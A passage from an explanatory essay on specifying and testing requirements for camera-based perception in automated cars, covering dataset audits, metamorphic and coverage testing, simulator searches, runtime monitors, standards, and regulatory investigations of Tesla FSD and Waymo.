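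| Complete | RQ12: partly hidden pedestrians | Some, behind gates or cars |
| Complete | RQ13: the effects of known faults, such as a scratched lens | None |
| Accurate | RQ14 to RQ16: every pedestrian labelled, in a box that contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large | Unknown, for lack of information about how anyone checked the boxes |
| Balanced | RQ17: comparable numbers of examples for each class and feature | Unknown until someone counts them |

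Gauerhof and colleagues explicitly judged only RQ7 and RQ8 satisfied.

Most of the requirements follow from what the car has to do. RQ11 comes from the 50 m stopping distance, and RQ13 from the requirement to cope with faults elsewhere in the system. The rules for boxes come from the requirement to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. If an annotator's box cut off an outstretched arm, a detector could match the box perfectly and still be wrong about where the person ends. A much larger box would include the arm but make the car treat free road as occupied, so the rules limit the excess to 10%. For someone 60 cm wide, that is 6 cm, which leaves nearly all of the 50 cm for the detector's own errors.

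RQ9 to RQ13 are less precise, since each requires a "sufficient" range without giving a number. JAAD contains some partly hidden pedestrians, but two auditors could disagree about whether there are enough. The gap in fog coverage is easier to establish, because the ODD includes fog and the dataset has none.

### What one score would have hidden

Gauerhof and colleagues also trained a detector on JAAD, using a small network of a kind that is now old. Its log-average miss rate was 29.03% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. This measure averages the miss rate over a range of cut-offs, from strict ones with very few false alarms to looser ones with about one per image. Broken down by the height of the figure and by how much of it was hidden, the rates were:

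| Height in pixels | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | Over 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

The detector did worst on small figures, which are mostly the distant ones that the car has to react to. If a camera spreads 1,280 pixels over a 50° field of view, an adult 50 m away is about 47 pixels tall, slightly too small even for the first row. An adult 100 to 200 pixels tall is 12 to 23 m away, but a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 25 m for comfortable braking alone. The exact distances depend on the lens, but the detector was clearly most reliable on people who were already too close for the car to stop comfortably.

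The dataset also limits what can be concluded from the scores. In snow, the detector missed 39.30% of small unobstructed figures, a lower rate than for figures of that size overall. This is weak evidence that it copes well with snow, because JAAD shows snow only on the ground, never falling, and dark clothing may stand out against white. There was no score for fog. Gauerhof and colleagues also could not test three of the requirements on the component. They had no processing chain for checking misses across successive frames, the dataset covered only five locations and nearly all the videos came from one of them, and they had neither images from worn cameras nor a validated way to simulate wear.

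The team found these gaps by comparing the dataset with a list of what the car needs. A low overall miss rate would not have revealed any of them.

### Turning requirements into tests

Collecting and labelling an image for every condition is slow, so testers also generate images. Generated images have no labels, so the tester may not know the correct output. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking whether two outputs are related as expected, rather than whether one output is correct.

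A test program can check the fog requirement automatically as written, for each fog density and each recording, and report every pedestrian the component no longer detects. The same method works for rotations. Hawkins and colleagues describe a classifier for chest X-rays that must tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees. Rotating each X-ray in one-degree steps in both directions gives 30 new images with the same label as the original. Their example is about enlarging a dataset, but the same images can serve as tests.

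Other tools replace the formula with a learned image generator. DeepRoad, which Hawkins and colleagues list among sources of verification evidence, synthesises varied driving scenes and tests for inconsistent behaviour. These scenes can look more realistic than those with fog added by a formula, but the generator may also blur or erase a pedestrian. A change in the detector's output is then correct, so someone has to inspect at least a sample of the apparent failures.

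Metamorphic tests cover only the conditions someone has chosen. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a systematic way to choose these conditions for camera faults. They list 22 sources of degradation in five groups: manufacturing variation, ageing, use, environment and interaction with other systems. Each source has two or three states, such as no, light or heavy scratches on the lens. They combine the states within each group and remove contradictory combinations, which leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations in the respective groups. They then use each situation to complete a requirement, for instance that the detector must find pedestrians from 50 m away with a lightly scratched lens.

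The 252 situations are manageable, but they omit combinations across groups, such as a scratched lens in low light. Including all of those would give about 81 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues also suggest calling scratches "high" if they impair object detection, but then no detector could meet a requirement to perform normally with high scratches. A physical definition, such as the share of the lens that is scratched, would avoid this. For the worst situations, it makes more sense to require the car to notice the fault and stop using the camera. The proposal is a position paper without an experiment, and it is meant for writing requirements, although each situation also describes a test.

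A compromise is to cover every combination of values for any two factors, instead of for all factors at once. For the stop sign detector, this reduces 1,728 combinations to 183 pairs, and each image covers 15 of them. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a measure of this type, k-projection coverage, as one way to find gaps in a test set. Sahu and Carlan add images to fill the gaps and measure the component again. If its score falls, the new images have exposed weaknesses and are worth keeping. They repeat the process with another measure of data quality.

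In both case studies, a stop sign recogniser and a network that marks railway track in images, the score fell on the enlarged test set. Treating this drop as a success reverses the usual attitude to test scores, but it is sensible when the aim is to find faults. However, images that a team selects because the component fails on them do not represent normal driving, so the miss rate on them does not estimate the miss rate on the road. The team needs a separate random sample to estimate that rate.

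### Searching a simulator for violations

A program can also search for failures automatically, as in Bennaceur and colleagues' 2026 study of a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. Their framework, REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail), starts from a grammar that defines the possible scenarios, each made up of an actor, an environment and a behaviour. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios from the grammar, runs them in the driving simulator CARLA and gives high scores to those that end in a collision, late braking or unnecessary braking. It then varies the high-scoring scenarios to produce the next generation. Engineers group the violations within the ODD by cause.

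The detector was YOLOv5s, a small network trained on ordinary photographs. In 25 baseline runs it detected both adults and children unreliably. The researchers then varied one factor at a time, with 15 runs per configuration for distance, direction and clothing, and five runs per type of pedestrian for fog. The car consistently failed to brake for children. They tried five repairs:

| Repair | Result |
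|---|---|
| Larger network | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled children | Collisions in the cases that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training with 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
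| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| More precise requirements | Explicit limits on visibility, processing time and confidence |

Braking gently when confidence is low required no change to the network. It would probably make the car brake unnecessarily more often, but Bennaceur and colleagues give no figure for the increase.

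They attribute the late braking with the larger network to its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. This explanation is hard to believe, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

The evidence that the further training worked is also limited. The 1,000 images of children came from CARLA, the same simulator used for the tests. The network had previously seen only photographs, so part of the gain may come from learning how CARLA draws people. The tests also had few runs. If the fog test after the further training again had five runs per type of pedestrian, five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. For the 2 collisions in 25 runs, the corresponding upper limit is about 23%.

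The experiment is more convincing as an example of how to diagnose a failure. Tracing the car's failure to brake to the detector's trouble with small figures pointed to the missing images.

### How companies specify perception

Interviews with engineers suggest that few development projects run as neatly as the AMLAS examples. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022 for *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. Participants in all seven group interviews discussed breaking requirements down into smaller ones. They could often estimate how accurate a perception system had to be for a given function, but found it much harder to work out how precisely annotators had to draw bounding boxes. One asked whether recognising 99% of the boxes was enough. Some said clients sent well-written annotation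 requirements with images that made the requirements impossible to meet.

Several participants rejected writing all the requirements first. They began with a rough set and refined it through simulation and road tests. This resembles the feedback between the stages of AMLAS, but it makes each requirement harder to trace to its data and tests.

The data stage looks weakest. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people working on critical systems in the car and telecommunications industries. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, which was often done by undocumented habit. Six said they had no requirements on the variety of the data or no criterion for its completeness. One had a requirement to collect images "under varying weather conditions" but did not know what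 that meant. Five found that the safety standards they used gave no suitable guidance on machine learning.

Companies that do write requirements have to keep them up to date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, held 16 interviews with people from 13 companies and three research institutes between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to mean the incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that build up when a team postpones work on them. When a company retrains a network or installs a better camera, the system's behaviour changes, but the specification and test evidence still describe the old version. Rules that differ between countries add more versions to maintain. Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of overdue checks and updates. Under AMLAS, a team has to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

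They also argue that requirements debt leads to more false alarms and missed detections. This is plausible, but interviews can't measure it. All three studies come from researchers in Gothenburg, and much of the evidence comes from the Swedish car industry, so the studies are not fully independent. They are good evidence that these problems exist in serious companies, but only weak evidence of how common the problems are.

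### Whether explicit requirements reduce failures

None of these studies compares the failure rates of components developed with and without explicit requirements. Bennaceur and colleagues state that they did not design their experiment to show that REAL is better than another process. They call for controlled comparisons with repeated runs, equal test budgets and common safety measures. One could give two groups of teams the same network, data budget and ODD, but ask only one group to write requirements. Outsiders would then test every component under conditions that neither group had seen.

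The existing evidence is indirect. Detection of children in the braking experiment and of wheelchair users in the earlier YOLO study improved after researchers identified each group as missing and added images of it. The images produced the improvement, and researchers used the requirement to decide which images to collect. An experienced team might have noticed the same gap without writing anything down. The JAAD audit is evidence that a list helps people find gaps, but it had no comparison group either.

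Explicit requirements are easy to defend as a way of making failures visible. They probably also make failures rarer, but none of these studies measured whether they do. A safety case doesn't settle that question, because it organises evidence about one system. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still see gaps to close before the safety case for an autonomous system is as strong as the one for a conventional safety-critical system.

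### Training to the test

Written requirements may also do harm, because a team that knows what the tests will cover can train the network to pass them without making it safer.

Hawkins and colleagues require the verification data to stay hidden from the developers, because a network can learn to handle any single test image without learning to handle others like it. For more critical components, they suggest that separate teams or even separate organisations do the testing.

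Hidden test images are less useful if developers can submit networks repeatedly. Suppose a network with an unacceptable miss rate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team submits 20 such networks and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Results on the same images are not fully independent, but the risk still grows with every attempt. Testers can limit the number of submissions, use new images each time, and record failed attempts in the verification log along with the successful one.

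Developers can know how the test images were made even if they never see them. If the requirement specifies a formula for fog, they can train on images made with the same formula, and the network may learn to undo that formula without getting better in real fog. The braking experiment has this weakness, since the training images and the tests came from one simulator. The remedy is to verify the network on fog from another source, such as road recordings or a fog chamber. If it also detects more people there, training for the requirement was justified.

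Training for the listed conditions may not improve performance under others, as the lack of correlation between corruptions in the ImageNet experiment suggests. A fixed list of tests therefore becomes less informative the longer a team works with it. Sahu and Carlan's approach of adding images that expose new weaknesses keeps the tests difficult, but scores from different rounds are then not comparable. A team can solve this by constantly changing one test collection to find faults and having an independent group hold back a random sample of the ODD to measure the miss rate.

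## Hazards that no requirement anticipated

A component can pass every test for its written requirements and still be dangerous in a situation that nobody wrote down. A set of requirements R₁ to Rₙ is complete if meeting all of them is enough for safety:

if a system meets R₁, …, Rₙ throughout its ODD, then P(h) ≤ the safety objective for h, for every hazard h

A team can check on paper whether every hazard on its list has a requirement, but not whether the list is complete, because that depends on which hazards occur on the road.

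### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can argue that a complete set is out of reach for exactly the tasks that engineers give to learned components:

1. Engineers train a network to find pedestrians or stop signs because nobody can write a rule that does it.
2. Without such a rule, the requirements are a finite list of conditions, such as fog, wheelchairs and scratched lenses.
3. The roads contain more conditions than any list.
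4. Developers deal with the conditions on the list, so the remaining danger lies in the ones that are missing.
5. Written requirements therefore leave out the cases that matter most.

The opening premise is widely accepted. Berry, who defends specifications for learned components, concedes that no usable specification picks out all and only the images that contain a stop sign. Abrecht and colleagues use the example of an intersection to support the claim that no list is long enough. An engineer can describe the intersection for planning software by listing lanes, signs and road users. A description for a camera must also include the lighting and the colour and texture of every object, and at the pixel level the combinations are practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues add that nobody can even determine which properties of the world are relevant.

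### How far necessary conditions reach

The usual reply is that a requirement can be a partial specification, which states a necessary condition for correct behaviour without defining a concept or naming a case. "The car must not drive into a solid object more than 20 cm high" applies to mattresses, fallen trees and objects that do not exist yet, although it defines none of them. A finite list of such conditions can cover an unlimited number of situations, so the sceptic's second premise is too narrow.

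Berry replies that measures, acceptable values and information about the context together make up a specification. In the formula D, S ⊨ R, his requirement R is to return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would. The specification S consists of measures such as recall and precision with their limits, and the assumptions D include the claim that the training data represent the real world. Whether S is enough for R is then an empirical question. He accepts that deciding it sometimes takes judgement, for example when a component just misses one limit and beats all the others.

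These replies show that engineers can write useful requirements for concepts they cannot define, but not that the requirements are complete. A general condition moves the gap from the requirements to the tests, because testers can only put objects on the track that they have thought of. Berry's specification fails without warning if D is false because the data lack electric scooters. Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in varied real situations rather than on test tracks or in simulation, since real recordings include details that nobody specified. That helps with common surprises, but rare ones will still be missing.

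Some duties also have little to do with physical contact. A car that passes a school bus while children are boarding may hit nobody and so satisfy the condition about solid objects. Somebody has to know that the law requires the car to stop.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", often shortened to SOTIF. It deals with dangers from a system in which nothing is broken, such as a working camera that low sun blinds. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

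| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian in daylight, whom the detector finds | Fog in which tests have shown that the detector misses people |
| Unknown | A new kind of cargo bicycle that the detector happens to handle | A new road sign that the detector does not recognise |

Abrecht and colleagues explain how harm arises according to the standard. A triggering condition, such as the new sign, exposes a weakness in the network, which was not trained on any similar sign. The network gives a wrong output, which may cause the car to behave dangerously. If the sign means "stop" and the network mistakes it for another sign that also means "stop", the output is wrong but the car still stops.

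Developers can make a known hazardous scenario safe by improving the system, or remove it by narrowing the ODD. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios to treat them the same way. The search will miss some, so clause 11 of the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires monitoring in the field, partly because roads and traffic change.

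Statistics offers a rough way to estimate how much is missing. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool for counting unseen species,

rate of new kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / distance driven

If a fleet meets 40 kinds of triggering condition in a million kilometres, and 12 of them only once, it should expect about 12 encounters with new kinds per further million kilometres. The estimate assumes that the next million kilometres resemble the last. It does not show how dangerous the new kinds are, and someone has to notice each one and decide what counts as a kind.

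ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the component from those of the vehicle, set requirements for the data, and argue from evidence that the component meets them. It also covers measures to take once the system is in operation. Abrecht and colleagues report that their catalogue of safety concerns helped inspire it. The document does not specify a miss rate or a fog density, so developers still have to derive those numbers from an analysis of the vehicle. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It is valid for three years, and ISO can renew it once before converting or withdrawing it.

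### Aviation guidance and driving rules

For now, aviation authorities keep learned components out of the most critical functions, which limits the damage a missing requirement can do. In nonbinding guidance from 2024, the European regulator asks applicants to define an operating domain for the learned component itself, show that the data cover that domain, and monitor whether inputs stay inside it.

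Road regulators have set no comparable limit, and a driverless car depends on learned perception from the start. Some binding rules do set concrete perception requirements. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads. For speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must detect what is ahead to a distance of at least 46 m. It must also recognise conditions that shorten this range and respond, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. A team could test a detector against both requirements, although the second leaves the manufacturer to decide how much shortening matters. The UN rules for driverless vehicles adopted in June 2026 rely more on the manufacturer's safety case.

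In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate suspected defects, order recalls and demand internal documents. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA threatens fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer. Under this system, the public may first see a perception requirement as the description of an alleged defect, after people have crashed.

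### Monitors that check the conditions

A car can also check while driving whether it is still in conditions where its perception works. Some monitors look for unusual inputs, some test whether outputs are plausible, and some track activity inside the network. The last kind needs access to the network's internals, and retraining the network can make the monitor obsolete.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a human-readable monitor. They record the conditions of each image, such as weather, type of road, time of day and contrast, and whether the perception component got the image right. An algorithm groups similar conditions and gives each group a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street with a contrast of 0.67. It then learns rules that predict from the conditions whether the component will make an error. Before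 release, engineers use these rules to choose the conditions in which the car may rely on the component. On the road, the monitor uses them to raise an alarm when conditions look unreliable. The monitor can keep learning when the team retrains the component.

For each group, the researchers calculate the share γ of images with an error and add a margin for the limited sample:

upper limit = γ + z × √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

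Here n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 8 errors in 400 images, γ is 2% and the upper limit is 3.4%. The formula fails for groups with the fewest errors. If a group of 400 images contains no errors, the margin is zero and the upper limit is 0%, whereas the 3/r rule gives 0.75%. Engineers who use such a monitor to define the ODD would need a different formula for these groups.

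Salvi and colleagues report that, on the data they tested, their monitor improved safety more than leading alternatives did while still allowing the car to keep driving. This result only compares monitors with each other, whereas a safety case needs absolute numbers for how many errors the monitor misses and how often it raises a false alarm. They acknowledge that their monitor's accuracy is often below 100%.

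Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when the monitor is fairly good. Suppose that the perception component gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong, and that a monitor catches 90 of these errors but also flags 5% of the correct images. It raises 585 alarms, of which 495 are false, and misses the other 10 errors. A car that braked at every alarm would brake for nearly 6% of the images. Raising the alarm threshold will reduce the false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more errors.

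The monitor also checks only the conditions its designers chose to record. If these are weather, road type, time of day and contrast, it cannot distinguish a clear afternoon with an overturned lorry on the road from an ordinary clear afternoon. It can detect that a car has left the written ODD, but not that the ODD omits a condition that matters.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough.

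NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage of an investigation into nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In some crashes that Tesla's answers revealed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling made crashes hard to identify, so NHTSA suspects that there were more. The second stage, which NHTSA (2026) opened in March, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and does not mean that NHTSA has found the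 cars defective.

Tesla had clearly anticipated the hazard, since it built a monitor for it. The requirement was unmet if Tesla had written down a detection distance for fog and FSD fell short of it, and missing if Tesla had set no such distance. NHTSA's questions are well chosen to find out which. In July 2026 it asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. It also asked how many images of fog, glare and dust the monitor's training and test data contain, and for the monitor's rates of false alarms and misses.

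Public descriptions of FSD suggest that its ODD excludes no driving conditions. NHTSA's letter quotes Tesla as writing that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that it "can operate in all conditions". These are marketing statements, and Tesla's internal documents may be more careful. But if the ODD does include all conditions, a monitor cannot detect when the system has left it.

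NHTSA's description of the alleged defect is itself an incomplete requirement. The system should "detect a degraded state" and "warn the driver appropriately", but NHTSA gives neither a visibility nor a warning time. The vehicle's motion can supply both. Suppose that a driver needs 3 seconds to take over and then brakes at 6 m/s². To stop for a stationary object within the visible distance, the speed v has to satisfy

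3v + v²/12 ≤ visibility

With 100 m of visibility, the highest safe speed is 21 m/s, or about 76 km/h. A testable requirement could have the monitor measure visibility and hold the car below the corresponding speed, with limits on how often it may overestimate visibility. It would also protect a driver who reacts to the alert but has no time left.

Part of the case concerns the driver alert rather than perception. Even a perfect monitor doesn't help if the driver overlooks its warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to know why.

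### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo after media reports that one of its driverless cars had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

According to Waymo, the cars correctly slowed or stopped for the school bus, but then set off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The company had designed the software not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. In some encounters, the software treated the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle and moved it to clear the path. This problem began only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.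 Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September and installed a correction in all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

On this account, two reasonable requirements conflicted, and the software gave priority to the wrong one. No requirement was missing, and the perception component had worked correctly. A complete set of requirements therefore has to include an order of priority. Checking for conflicts is laborious, since 100 requirements form 4,950 pairs, and a conflict between two of them may stay hidden until an update elsewhere makes both apply at once.

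An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the correction, does involve perception. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. In clear weather and daylight, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

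The system as a whole did not meet the existing requirement to stay stopped. A human made the immediate error. But the car would not have needed the assistant's help if its perception system had reported the flashing lights with enough confidence, so a limit on the miss rate for active bus signals might have prevented the request. A requirement on what to do in doubt would be easier to meet. The car could stay put until its own cameras confirm that the lights are off and the arm is folded, whatever the assistant answers. Cars would then occasionally get stuck near parked buses. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

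Human behaviour would be a poor standard here. Five other vehicles, apparently all with human drivers, passed the same bus.

The correction may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a review of its effectiveness in 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. These later incidents could have come from the same conflict, from misread signals or from wrong answers by remote staff, and each cause would need a different repair. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging but weak evidence that the correction worked, because the period includes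 the summer holidays and not every violation leads to a citation.

At the end of November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles for two further faults. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Low sun, fog, dust, school buses, closed lanes and police officers would appear on almost any list of conditions. The trouble in these cases seems to have come from limits nobody set, rules that conflicted, or requirements the system did not meet, rather than from unlisted conditions, where the sceptic expects the remaining danger to lie. However, the cases are not a fair sample, because investigators look for patterns, and a fault that appears once in strange circumstances is much less likely to prompt a recall.

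### Driving models without a separate perception output

An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Tesla described version 12 of FSD, released in 2024, as this kind of model. Such a model need not output "pedestrian, 40 m ahead" at any stage. Without such outputs, engineers cannot calculate a miss rate or use a perception contract to bound the error in an estimate.

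The hazards, the ODD and the safety objectives stay the same, because they belong to the vehicle. Engineers can also still control what goes into the model. The natural place for the requirement is therefore the planned path. In the earlier crossing example, the car had to stop 3 m short of a crossing if someone was on it. If a is the car's deceleration when it brakes and d the distance to the crossing, the planned speed has to satisfy

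v(d) ≤ √(2a(d − 3))

With hard braking (a = 5.6 m/s²), the limit is 60 km/h at 28 m and 32 km/h at 10 m. Gentler braking would lower both limits. A test program can check every planned path against the limit without knowing whether the model detected anyone.

Passing a pedestrian-crossing test is weaker evidence for a model that outputs a path than for a detector, because the car might slow down for the stripes and not for the person. Testers can check for this by removing the pedestrian from the scene and running the model again. If the path stays the same, the test doesn't show whether the model can find pedestrians, and testers should repeat it with the person on a stretch of road without a crossing.

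A detector should give the same answer in fog as in clear air, but a careful driver slows down in fog, so a robustness requirement should not demand an unchanged path. A one-sided condition fits better. Fog may lower the planned speed but never raise it, and the car must still stop for everyone it stops for in clear air. The range of fog that humans tolerate can set how much fog the test includes.

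An end-to-end model costs more to test than a detector. Recordings are enough to test a detector, and they can also show whether an end-to-end model starts to brake in time. But once the model's speed or position differs from that of the car that made the recording, the later images no longer match what the model's cameras would see. The rest of the test needs a simulator with realistic images or a real car on a track.

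Some end-to-end models output a list of objects alongside the path. Engineers can apply ordinary perception requirements to that list, but the model may not use the list when it plans. It could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that would hit the pedestrian. The list is evidence about the driving only if developers show that the list and the path change together, for example by adding and removing people in many scenes.

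A more conventional solution is an independent detector that can veto the planned path. This reintroduces a component with a miss rate and a required detection distance, and a backup reliable enough to trust needs sophisticated perception of its own.

A separate output also helps investigators after a crash. NHTSA could establish that FSD had lost track of vehicles ahead, and it has asked Tesla for both the planned path and a reconstruction of what the driver's screen showed. If a model recorded only its path, investigators would know that the car had not braked, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it had failed to detect the vehicle ahead or had detected it and driven on.
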